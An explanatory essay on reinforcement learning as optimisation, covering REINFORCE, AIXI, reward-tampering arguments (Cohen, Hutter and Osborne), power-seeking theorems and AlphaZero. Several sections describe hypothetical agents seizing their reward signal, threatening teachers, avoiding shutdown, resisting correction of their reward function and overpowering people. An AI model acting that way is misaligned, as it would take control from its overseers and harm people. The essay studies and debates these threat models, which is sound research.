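# Reinforcement learning as optimisation: whether agents that learn from their environment become superintelligent optimisers

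## What it means to call reinforcement learning an optimiser

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that it tends to obtain more reward. Researchers have used it to build backgammon and Go players, autopilots for acrobatic helicopters and, more recently, language models that reason before they answer. In supervised learning, a program studies examples that include the correct answer, whereas an RL program gets only a score for what it did and has to discover by trial which actions score well.

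Textbooks usually describe reinforcement learning (RL) as maximising reward. Some writers have concluded from this wording that a capable RL agent will itself be a maximiser of reward, and that enough training would make it a superintelligent one. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability, including the ability of large organisations, across a very broad range of tasks. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the 1990s learned by RL and eventually outplayed the best people in the world, but it was not superintelligent because it could do nothing else. Whether the writers' conclusion follows depends on what does the maximising, and the word "optimiser" can refer to several different things.

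### Agent, environment, policy, return

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the learner and decision-maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. The environment can be a game, a simulator, a sandbox for running code or the physical world. At each step the agent observes something and acts, and the environment responds with a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, written π. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network whose weights determine how the agent behaves.

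Actions can pay off long after the agent takes them, so RL scores an agent by its return: the sum of rewards over an episode (one game, say) or a lifetime, often with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the effect of the discount factor, γ. When γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so discounting favours the quicker route. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts.

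The objective of RL is then to find

π* = argmax over π of E[G | π]

The goal is to find, among all possible policies, the one with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over chance events in the environment and any randomness in the policy itself.

This formula ranks policies by their results and does not describe how a policy works inside. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that the whole field has the same gap. RL has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. But it has no standard model of an agent, and treats the agent as whatever produces a solution.

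### Three families of methods

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's weights directly. The agent acts with some randomness, and the algorithm works out which small change to the weights would have made each of its actions more likely. It moves the weights in that direction, and moves them further if the return was high. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the classic version, REINFORCE, and showed that its weight changes follow the gradient of expected reward, which is the direction of steepest increase. Developers train language models with PPO, a later policy-gradient method, among other algorithms. For many common kinds of policy, these methods provably converge to a local optimum, a point from which no small change helps, though a quite different policy might still do better. They can be slow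 to converge because their estimates of the gradient are noisy.

Value-based methods learn to predict returns and leave the policy implicit. The algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s, and the agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. It has to try other actions now and then, since otherwise it might never find a better one. In Q-learning, the best-known example, each step nudges the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next:

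Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state and η is a small step size. A large reward far away thus spreads backwards through the estimates, one step at a time. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* warns that Q-learning may diverge when a neural network replaces the table of estimates.

Both of these families are model-free, meaning they have no built-in planner. Model-based methods predict what would happen next under each action and use the predictions to plan, for instance by looking several moves ahead. Some use a model the designer already has, such as the rules of chess, while others learn one from data, a distinction that *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses in its taxonomy. Model-based methods are attractive because they can learn from fewer interactions with the environment. A model-free learner may need an enormous number to find a good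 policy, which is a serious problem when each one costs money or wears out a robot.

### One REINFORCE update, worked through

A slot machine with two arms is an example of the simplest of the problems known as bandits. In this example, the left arm pays 1 and the right arm pays 0. The policy has a single weight θ and pulls left with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), a sigmoid curve that rises from 0 to 1. The weight starts at 0, so the chance of pulling left starts at 50%.

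Suppose the first pull is left, and it pays. REINFORCE changes the weight by the step size, times the reward, times the rate at which the log-probability of the chosen action changes with the weight. For a left pull that rate is 1 − σ(θ), which is 0.5 at the start. With a step size of 1,

θ = 0 + 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

and σ(0.5) is 0.62, so the chance of left has risen from 50% to 62%. A second paying pull adds a further 0.38 to the weight and brings the chance to 71%. A pull on the right arm changes nothing, because its reward of 0 wipes out the product.

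At the start, the update is 0.5 half the time and 0 the other half, or 0.25 on average. The slope of the expected reward at θ = 0 is also 0.25, which is an example of Williams's result. Practical versions subtract a baseline, typically an estimate of the average reward, from the reward before multiplying. With a baseline of 0.5, a left pull and a right pull both raise the weight by 0.25, so the average stays the same and the noise disappears.

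The reward appears only once, as a multiplier in the update. The policy computes σ(θ) and does not take the reward as an input, so only the update responds directly to the payout. Suppose training continues until the weight reaches 3, and the engineer then freezes it. The policy pulls left 95% of the time, and will keep doing so even if someone swaps the arms so that only the right one pays. If training resumes, each paying pull on the right lowers the weight, and the policy eventually switches to favouring the right arm.

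The one-weight example shows that the algorithm does not automatically give a policy a desire for reward, or even a concept of it. The example is too small to show that no policy can represent reward. A large network could form an internal estimate of which actions lead to reward, if that helped it get more of it. Some designers include past rewards in the policy's observations, and a language model has typically been trained on text about rewards and graders before its RL training begins.

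### Four things called an optimiser

Stating a maximisation problem does not perform the maximisation, so the word "argmax" in the RL problem is not enough to make RL an optimiser, although people sometimes call it one for that reason alone.

The training algorithm REINFORCE is an optimiser in the ordinary engineering sense because it adjusts the agent's weights so that expected reward tends to increase. Whatever inside the agent leads to higher reward therefore tends to grow stronger, and this tendency is the optimisation pressure of training.

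A policy can also optimise while it runs, by searching among options for the one that best meets some criterion. A chess program does this when it examines thousands of continuations before moving. A trained network that carries out such a search itself is an inner optimiser. Its criterion might be something other than reward, such as checkmate or the shortest path to an exit.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. This definition concerns the agent's choices, so an agent could meet it without explicit search or an internal symbol for reward.

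An optimising algorithm produced the one-weight bandit policy, but the policy neither searches nor pursues reward. An agent can also search without pursuing reward. *My AGI Threat Model*, an essay on the risks of model-based RL, describes an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and judges the imagined outcomes with a learned value function. Such an agent is goal-directed by design, so there is no need to argue about whether it "really" has goals. But its goals at any moment are whatever its value function currently rates highly, and that function may not match the reward that shaped it during training. The planner would be a reward optimiser by design only if it scored its plans by the reward they would bring.

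The distinction between training and acting is easiest to see when training stops. *Two notions of a goal* treats learning and action selection as two optimisation processes, and notes that an agent with a training cut-off continues only action selection after deployment. A continual learner, like a person, keeps doing both at once, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret. A bandit player that never stops updating will switch arms when the higher payout moves to the other arm. It will seem to an onlooker to be pursuing reward, although its policy at each instant is the same sigmoid, in which reward does not appear.

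### The argument from the definition

The inference from the definition of RL to a superintelligent maximiser has four steps.

1. RL maximises reward.
2. A capable RL agent is the result of RL.
3. So a capable RL agent maximises reward.
4. So the more capable the agent, the stronger a maximiser of reward it is, and with enough training it becomes a superintelligent one.

The argument goes wrong between steps 2 and 3. In step 1, "RL" means the problem or the algorithm that works on it, but by step 3 it is the trained agent that maximises. An algorithm that maximises something need not produce an agent that does, just as a sieve sorts pebbles that do no sorting themselves. Sutton and Barto note that "reinforcement learning" names a problem, a class of methods and a field of study, and warn that failing to separate the problem from the methods has caused much confusion.

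Their own phrasing is sometimes unclear. Abel and colleagues quote their explanation that the goal of maximising reward does not commit an agent to reaching the maximum, since the agent is "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". This is a fair description of a policy together with the algorithm that keeps updating it, but applying it to a frozen policy is a further claim, which the bandit example contradicts.

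The reward hypothesis can be misread in a similar way. It is Sutton's proposal that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising a cumulative reward. The proposal is that someone could write down a reward that captures a given goal, so it doesn't imply that training an agent with a reward gives the agent a matching goal. Even the proposal itself holds only under certain conditions. Bowling and colleagues proved in 2023 that a standard reward function can represent a set of preferences only if the preferences obey five axioms. One of these, completeness, requires that any two outcomes, however different, be either ranked or tied.

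Step 4 has a separate gap, because a policy can earn the highest possible return without being superintelligent. The best policy for the two-armed bandit pulls left every time and earns 1 per pull. No further training can improve it, but it is capable only at the bandit. Getting from high return to superintelligence requires environments rich enough to demand general ability and a method that can learn from them. "Reward is enough" (2021) conjectures that reward could drive powerful RL agents in rich environments to develop general intelligence. This could be true even of agents that never come to care about reward.

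Step 3 could still be true. Training might well produce agents that pursue reward, and there are serious arguments that it sometimes will. Those arguments must be based on what training does to an agent, because the definition alone doesn't show that the agent will pursue reward.

### Who has argued this way

In his 2014 book on superintelligence, Nick Bostrom wrote that RL methods typically involve creating a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal, and that this has "an inherent tendency to produce the wireheading failure mode" as the system grows more intelligent. Wireheading means that the agent takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task. The word "typically" allows for some exceptions, but Bostrom infers the failure from what RL is supposed to create, without explaining how training would create it. Some people make a blunter version of the argument in online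 discussions, claiming that RL implies self-preservation because a dead agent collects no more reward.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone is a less clear case. Turner has cited it as a leading example of predicting doom from the definition of RL, but in item 16 Yudkowsky argues nearly the opposite. He writes that even hard training on an exact loss function (the score that training is meant to reduce) does not create an AI that keeps pursuing that function in new circumstances. His evidence is that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness and humans do not pursue it. *Two notions of a goal* finds evolution an unhelpful comparison for separating learning from acting, since people acquire most of their aims from feedback within their own lives, but this objection does not refute Yudkowsky's claim about training.

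The passages about reward come just after, in items 18 and 19. Item 18 is conditional. If an AI did end up strongly optimising its reward signal, the result would be lethal, because deceiving or replacing the human operators also produces high reward. Turner has better support in the remark in item 19 that, in so far as current methods work at all, on paper they work only for aligning an AI to functions of its sense data and its reward. That remark implies that training would instil reward as a goal if it went to plan, but it does not predict that training will do so.

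Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, is the most prominent person associated with the argument, but the attribution rests on a disputed slide. Turner heard him speak at an alignment workshop and took the slide to mean that trained policies will by default maximise reward, even in situations unlike those of their training. Another commentator thought the two had misunderstood each other, and that Bengio was describing the training process, which does search for a policy that maximises estimated reward. Turner answered that the next slide cited Michael Cohen's work on advanced agents that intervene in the provision of their own reward, and that Bengio had disagreed with him in person. He also reported that Bengio later seemed to back down, which Turner could not reconcile with the slides. The evidence that Bengio made the argument is therefore one opponent's account of a talk, with some support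 from its context. Cohen's own argument rests on explicit assumptions rather than definitions. One is that a sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human would, and a critic can reject any of the assumptions individually.

### RL as a way of posing a problem

A more radical reply is that "RL" describes no particular kind of agent. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in 2020 that RL is a problem statement, not a technique, and that it is almost the most general problem statement possible. Anyone who tries to formalise "doing a task well", with no further constraints, ends up with RL. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig similarly write in their AI textbook that RL might be considered to encompass all of AI.

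*Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which asks whether a technique from finance counts as RL, reads Sutton and Barto similarly. On this reading, RL is defined by the problem of learning through interaction to achieve a goal, and value functions, policies and models are tools that a method may or may not use. REINFORCE, for example, uses no value function, and everyone accepts it as RL. On this view, step 1 of the definitional argument is only a remark about notation, since almost any task can be written as maximising a reward. General claims about what RL agents want, including the claim that they do *not* want reward, also become suspect.

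Some AI safety researchers prefer to define RL more narrowly, as learning in which outputs can be better or worse but nobody can say, even afterwards, what the ideal output would have been, so the system has to explore. This excludes a language model that has only learned to predict text, and includes AlphaZero, the program that taught itself Go and chess. It also gives a reason for concern that doesn't depend on the word "maximise", which is that the behaviour of a system that finds its own solutions is hard to predict. But exploration is part of the learning process, and we can't infer from this definition what the trained agent is trying to achieve.

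Particular systems can settle questions that the definition leaves open, and they bear on different steps. AIXI, a theoretical agent, maximises reward by construction, so step 3 is true of it by stipulation and the remaining question is what would follow. For trained agents, step 3 is an open question. It arises for an imagined robot that could press its own reward button, for networks that learned the video game CoinRun and the puzzle Sokoban, for a simulated training run over many environments, and for OpenAI's language model o3, in which researchers measured reward-seeking as training went on. A recurrent network that faces a bandit with changing payouts bears on one part of that step, whether an algorithm without a planner can produce a policy that optimises as it runs. AlphaZero bears on both steps 3 and 4 because it searches and is superhuman, but only within the rules of a game. DeepSeek-R1,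 a language model trained with RL to reason at length, bears on step 4, as does David Silver and Sutton's proposal to reach superintelligence through agents' own experience instead of human data.

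## AIXI: an agent that maximises reward by construction

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns about an unknown environment and always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. No computer could finish the calculation it requires, but the definition still lets us ask what a very capable reward maximiser would do.

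### The definition, step by step

AIXI lives for a fixed number of cycles, m. Cycle k consists of an action aₖ, an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ.

AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each hypothesis is a program q that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. A program that is ℓ(q) bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler environments count for more. This weighting goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. AIXI learns only by discarding programs whose output disagrees with what actually happens. The remaining programs keep their relative weights.

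Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program q that would output o₁r₁…oₘrₘ in response to the actions a₁…aₘ, so it gives the weight of one possible course of events. The square brackets hold the total reward AIXI would collect in that course of events from now until the end of its life. The alternating sums and maxima work backwards from the final cycle to the present one, averaging over what the environment might do and picking the best action at each step.

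Suppose that only two programs are still consistent with what AIXI has observed, and that both describe a slot machine whose left arm always pays 0.5. In the 10-bit program the right arm always pays 0, and in the 12-bit program it always pays 1. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI gives the right arm a 20% chance of paying 1. With one pull left, AIXI pulls the left arm, because it expects 0.5 from the left and 0.2 from the right. With ten pulls left, staying on the left would bring 5, while trying the right arm once and then sticking with the better arm would bring an expected 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.6. AIXI therefore tries the right arm because this raises its expected reward, without needing any built-in curiosity. The two plans tie at four pulls, and trying the right arm is better when more than four remain.

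Unlike the one-weight bandit policy, AIXI uses predicted reward in the calculation that selects its action.

### Intelligence defined as expected reward

Shane Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to define intelligence itself. Their informal definition is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns this into a formula for the intelligence of an agent π:

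Υ(π) = Σ(μ ∈ E) 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here E is the set of all computable environments in which total reward is bounded, and V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that simulates it. The score averages expected reward over these environments, giving more weight to simpler ones.

AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximises exactly this weighted average. The most intelligent agent on this scale is therefore a reward maximiser, but only because Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as the collection of reward. An agent with a lower score can be superintelligent without being a reward maximiser. Legg and Hutter point out that their formula places no limits on how an agent works inside, and the same is true of the RL objective. An agent that pursued solving puzzles could outscore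 every human if solving puzzles happened to earn reward in most environments.

The scores also depend on the programming language used to measure program length, which the theory does not specify. Leike and Hutter, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), proved that one choice of language gives AIXI a score near zero, and that another gives a near-perfect score to an agent that does nothing. A bad choice can also give AIXI what they call a dogmatic prior, which makes it almost certain from the start that any departure from some fixed policy will bring zero reward for ever. AIXI therefore never departs from the policy and never discovers the mistake. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding deliberate exploration can ease the problem.

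### An agent that seizes its own reward signal

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes a grid where an agent that steps on a particular tile can alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads about 10^16. For a reward maximiser, stepping on the tile is rational "almost by definition".

In a 2012 survey, Hutter guessed that AIXI would probably not hack its reward system, because the hack would lead to death and so to little reward in the long run. He thought it might well manipulate or threaten its teacher, though. Ten years later he co-wrote an argument that a sufficiently advanced agent would take over its reward signal. The two positions are fairly close, because Hutter's 2012 reason for restraint would not apply to an agent that could secure its own survival.

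Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, start from a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera points at the box, and software reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Because the box is always right, the usual worry that the designers measured the wrong thing does not arise.

The agent has to work out what its reward depends on. One hypothesis, the box model (Cohen calls it distal), is that reward equals the number on the box. Another, the camera model (proximal), is that reward equals the number the camera sees. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models fit every reward the agent has received, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish between them. Pressing a button that marks some readings as void does not obviously help either. Cohen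 said in the Hear This Idea episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* that the camera model could include the button as an extra clause.

The agent can test the two models by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The box model predicts no change in reward, and the camera model predicts a reward of 1. The reward will be 1, because the software passes on whatever the camera sees. An agent that runs the test abandons the box model, so it no longer has the goal of making the world good.

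The argument needs six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so it runs a test when the information is worth the cost.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias against the camera model.
4. The test is cheap.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably bring it about.
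6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent arrives at the camera model. The fifth implies that it can probably find a way to gain lasting control of what the camera sees, and the sixth implies that people will fail to stop it.

Cohen and colleagues expect a reward maximiser to come into conflict with people over resources because it can always benefit from making its reward more secure. Even an agent with a 0.999999 probability of maximal reward can gain by raising that probability. It could do so by guarding the camera against people, equipment failure or a comet, all of which takes energy that people would like to use for growing food. Minor tampering would not help the agent, because the operators would notice and switch it off. For the same reason, Cohen doubts that the argument applies to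 agents too weak to take over the world.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that human preferences are too complex to write down, so a sufficiently capable agent pursuing any fixed objective will tend to cause a catastrophe. Cohen's argument would apply even if someone had written the preferences down perfectly, because it depends on how the reward physically reaches the agent.

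### Testing the assumptions

AIXI satisfies the first two assumptions by design, provided its prior is reasonable. The third depends on how many bits each model takes to write. If the camera model takes 20 more bits than the box model, it starts out about a million times less likely. Whether a test is still worthwhile depends on how long the agent expects to keep running and how much reward is at stake, as with the slot machine.

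The third assumption varies most from one agent to another. Cohen grants that it fails for a chess program. A world consisting of a chessboard, where winning brings reward, is far simpler to describe than a planet with a computer on it whose memory records the results of simulated chess games. He expects this gap in complexity to shrink for agents that do economically useful work, since they have to model computers, cameras and people anyway. This claim about how future systems will generalise is plausible, but the mathematics of AIXI does not establish it.

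The other assumptions have exceptions too, and Cohen identified several of them himself:

- Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that judges each plan by the worst of its plausible models. If one of those models ties reward to the operators' satisfaction, tampering looks bad and the agent never tries it. This agent violates the second assumption.
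- A myopic agent, which cares only about its next few rewards, has little to gain from an experiment. It is in the position of AIXI with one pull left, and the fourth assumption fails.
- Cohen has also proposed sealing an agent in a room with its operator and having it care only about rewards that arrive before the door opens. If the room is secure, the agent has no way to seize power in time, and the fifth assumption fails.
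- An agent that knows it will receive no more rewards cannot run the test at all. Cohen expects it to serve both models at once, by holding up the paper *and* improving the world.

The last exception could cover many systems, because developers often stop training before deployment. Cohen replies that continual learning will be so useful that few developers will give it up without a good reason.

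The fifth assumption seems the most weakly reasoned, because it treats our failure to prove that an agent couldn't take control of the world as grounds for thinking it probably could. Cohen would put the burden of proof on anyone who says that a very advanced agent could find *no* way of doing it. He doubts the second assumption more. In a prize essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he gave it a 40% chance of failing for at least 40% of the extremely advanced agents that incautious developers might run. He gave the fifth a 15% chance of failing for at least 10% of them. He deliberately tilted these figures towards optimism and still estimated a 39% chance of existential catastrophe if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The figures are his personal judgements.

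Critics have mostly disputed the first assumption. In a 2022 essay, Turner denied that trained agents will generally have reward as their goal, and an agent without that goal has no obvious need to work out where reward comes from. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that is repeatedly given unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it must treat the score as evidence of what counts as success, test its guesses and then pursue whatever works. Cohen regards this as deliberately optimising reward, whatever deeper motive the agent may have.

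One reader of the essay objected that a person playing a new game uses the score in this way and still doesn't want points that come from cheating. The objection seems right, but it doesn't refute the argument. In Cohen's terms, a player who ignores points from cheating has a strong bias towards the box model. He says that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same agent. The disagreement over the first assumption is therefore largely a disagreement over the third, about which hypotheses training will lead an agent to take seriously.

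Another objection is Yudkowsky's point that humans are indifferent to genetic fitness. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and acts only on what has happened, so it has not yet had time to adapt people to sperm banks. An RL algorithm with a model of the world can train a policy on imagined situations before they arise. But this would produce an agent that tampers only if the imagined situations included successful tampering and the algorithm rewarded it, and developers would have good reason to prevent that.

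### Taking away the incentive to tamper

If AIXI's behaviour follows from what it maximises, designers could change what it maximises. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study this with causal diagrams, in which an arrow means that one thing can influence another. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. In practice the reward function is usually a program on a nearby computer, so a standard agent has two paths:

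```
Standard agent
  action → state of the world → reward
  action → later reward function → reward

Redesigned agent
  action → state of the world → reward
  action → later reward function   (no arrow to reward)
  current reward function → reward
```

The redesigned agent scores every imagined future with its current reward function, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. Rewriting the function would not raise any plan's score, so the agent no longer has a direct reason to tamper with it.

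Changing the agent's reward function would change its later actions and therefore the world, which the agent still judges by its current function. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its reward function from everyone, including operators who want to correct a mistake. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a second version, which plans as though its current function will never change.

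A small grid containing rocks and diamonds illustrates the difference. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can walk past a user who corrects the function, or step on tiles that alter it. A standard agent uses the tiles to make both objects rewarding and collects both. The redesigned agent that foresees changes to its reward function avoids the user and gathers rocks, while the version that ignores future changes lets the user correct the function and gathers diamonds.

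The guarantee holds only if reward depends solely on the state of the world and changing the reward function does not itself affect that state. If people could read the function, for example, the agent might change it in order to look cooperative.

The redesign also does not protect the function's inputs, which a piece of paper in front of a camera can corrupt. Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering as a separate problem with its own remedies. Cohen objects that their remedy requires the designers to supply an accurate model of the environment, which nobody can write for the real world.

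The analysis still shows that an agent like AIXI can plan very well without having a drive to control its reward signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates planning ability from this drive more generally by replacing AIXI's sum of rewards with other utility functions and proving that an optimal policy still exists. In both cases, though, the designers choose the objective directly. Everitt and colleagues explicitly set aside the possibility that a trained network develops its own objective.

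### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Tampering aside, a maximiser might seek power because power helps with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) formalises this idea. It defines the power of a state as, roughly, the best return the agent can get from that state, averaged over the reward functions the agent might have.

A simple example is an agent that can either switch itself off, which is a single state with no exit, or enter a room with three states, any of which it can occupy for as long as it likes. Each of the four states has a different reward, assigned at random. A patient agent goes to the state with the highest reward. That state is in the room in 18 of the 24 possible assignments, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown in three quarters of cases.

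The theorems generalise this count. If the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions, meaning most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Under a further condition on which states the agent can reach, actions that keep more options open also tend to be optimal. The theorems concern optimal policies, and they do not show that training finds such policies or that the policies harm anyone. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

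Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, disputes the inference from the theorems to human extinction or disempowerment, not the mathematics. An agent may prefer to keep its options open without wanting this strongly enough to disempower humanity. Designers also do not choose reward functions by shuffling rewards among outcomes. We have no reason to expect a decent passer-by to mug an old lady instead of helping her across the road, even though most ways of shuffling moral values among the passer-by's options would count against helping her.

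He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. One response is that a sophisticated agent would see Dreamland as little different from being switched off, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. If agents would go to Dreamland, the danger has an easy fix. This is a strong objection to using the count as a forecast, but it doesn't refute the older, informal point that resources and survival are useful for many goals.

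Thorstad also objects that these models make agents wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to see why they should not. This objection does not apply to AIXI, because even if it predicted human moral judgements perfectly, they would affect its choices only where they affected its reward. But he is right that anyone who attributes such indifference to a system whose goals come from training must argue for it rather than assume it.

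### Is AIXI the limit of real agents?

AIXI is only limit-computable, which means that a program could make a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that would eventually settle on the right answer, but nobody could tell when it had settled. Practical versions can only approximate it. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) replaces the set of all programs with a more manageable set of models and plans with limited resources. Hutter reports that a single such agent learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without receiving the rules. The agent was much weaker than AIXI, but it was a reward maximiser in the same sense, because its designers had built in a planner that compared actions by predicted reward.

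Hutter sees AIXI as the "gold standard" that practical general-purpose systems should aim for, and regards existing approaches to AI as approximations to it. DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats AIXI as the upper bound on intelligence as Legg and Hutter measure it. Cohen expects trained agents to become reward maximisers like AIXI as algorithms get better at eliminating policies that collect less reward. He finds it hard to believe that an agent could far outdo people at collecting reward, in all sorts of settings, without trying to.

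The opposing view is that scoring well does not by itself make a trained network a smaller version of AIXI. Thorstad distinguishes what training rewards from what the trained system optimises internally, if it optimises anything. A network that predicts reward and one that pursues the task could earn the same return throughout training. They would behave differently only where earning reward and doing the task required different actions.

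The Legg–Hutter average includes environments in which an agent can earn reward only by tampering with the signal, so an agent whose score came close enough to AIXI's would have to tamper in those environments. But real training covers a limited range of environments, and developers try to exclude those where tampering earns reward. Within that range, a network can reach the highest possible return without ever having to choose between the task and the reward.

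## AlphaZero: a superhuman planner inside the rules of a game

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, is a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, then beat a champion program in each game. Like AIXI, it chooses an action by looking ahead to where it leads, but unlike AIXI, it is given the rules of its environment and only has to learn which moves are good.

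The first program in the series, AlphaGo, learned partly from records of human games. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, and AlphaZero extended the method to other board games. David Silver led the work and has since founded a company to pursue superintelligence through RL.

### How the program searches and learns

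AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a board position and gives each move a probability, a first guess at how good the move is. It also estimates the result of the game, which in Go amounts to the chance of winning.

The search improves on these guesses by running simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and plays moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates this position, and the search updates the average value of every move that led there. If a simulation reaches the end of the game, the search uses the result under the rules instead of the network's estimate.

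The search also needs a way to decide which moves to try in a simulation. AlphaZero took over its approach from AlphaGo Zero, for which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give this rule: in position s, take the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that simulations have reached after move a, and P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move. N(s, a) counts the simulations that have tried the move, and N(s) is the total for all moves from position s. The second term is an exploration bonus, scaled by the constant c. The bonus is large for a move that the network recommends but the search has hardly tried.

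Suppose there are only two moves, A and B. The network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. After 100 simulations, the search has tried A 91 times, with an average value of 0.61, and B nine times, with an average of 0.50. With c = 1, the scores are

A: 0.61 + 0.8 × 10 / 92 = 0.697

B: 0.50 + 0.2 × 10 / 10 = 0.700

The next simulation therefore tries B, although A looks better so far. If it finds another position worth 0.50, B's score drops to 0.683 and the search goes back to A. If it finds a strong continuation worth 0.90, B's average rises to 0.54 and its score to 0.723, so the search tries B again.

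When the simulations run out, the program plays the move it tried most often. During training, it instead picks moves at random in proportion to these counts, which makes the games more varied.

Each training game ends with a reward set by the rules: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then moves the network's estimate for each position towards the game's actual result, and its move probabilities towards the proportions in which the search tried the moves. If the search in the example had stopped after 100 simulations, training would have pushed the network from 80% and 20% towards 91% and 9%. The improved network makes later searches stronger, and those searches provide better training targets.

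AlphaZero's network learns to predict the reward, and its search uses those predictions to choose moves, whereas REINFORCE uses reward only to scale its updates.

### Training times and match results

AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, playing 4.9 million games against itself, and then won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days and won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. This network predicted experts' moves more accurately, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day, so RL had found a better way of playing than the human examples showed.

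*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) contains the full evaluation of AlphaZero. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. It was this fast only because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated the games in parallel. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a former computer world champion, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against the shogi champion Elmo and 61% against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for the same number of steps.

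Stockfish examined about 60 million positions per second and AlphaZero about 60,000. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, apparently because its network directed the search to the most promising moves.

Much of the strength also comes from the search. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 after 40 days of training. Its network alone, playing the move to which it assigned the highest probability, scored 3,055, slightly below the early AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015.

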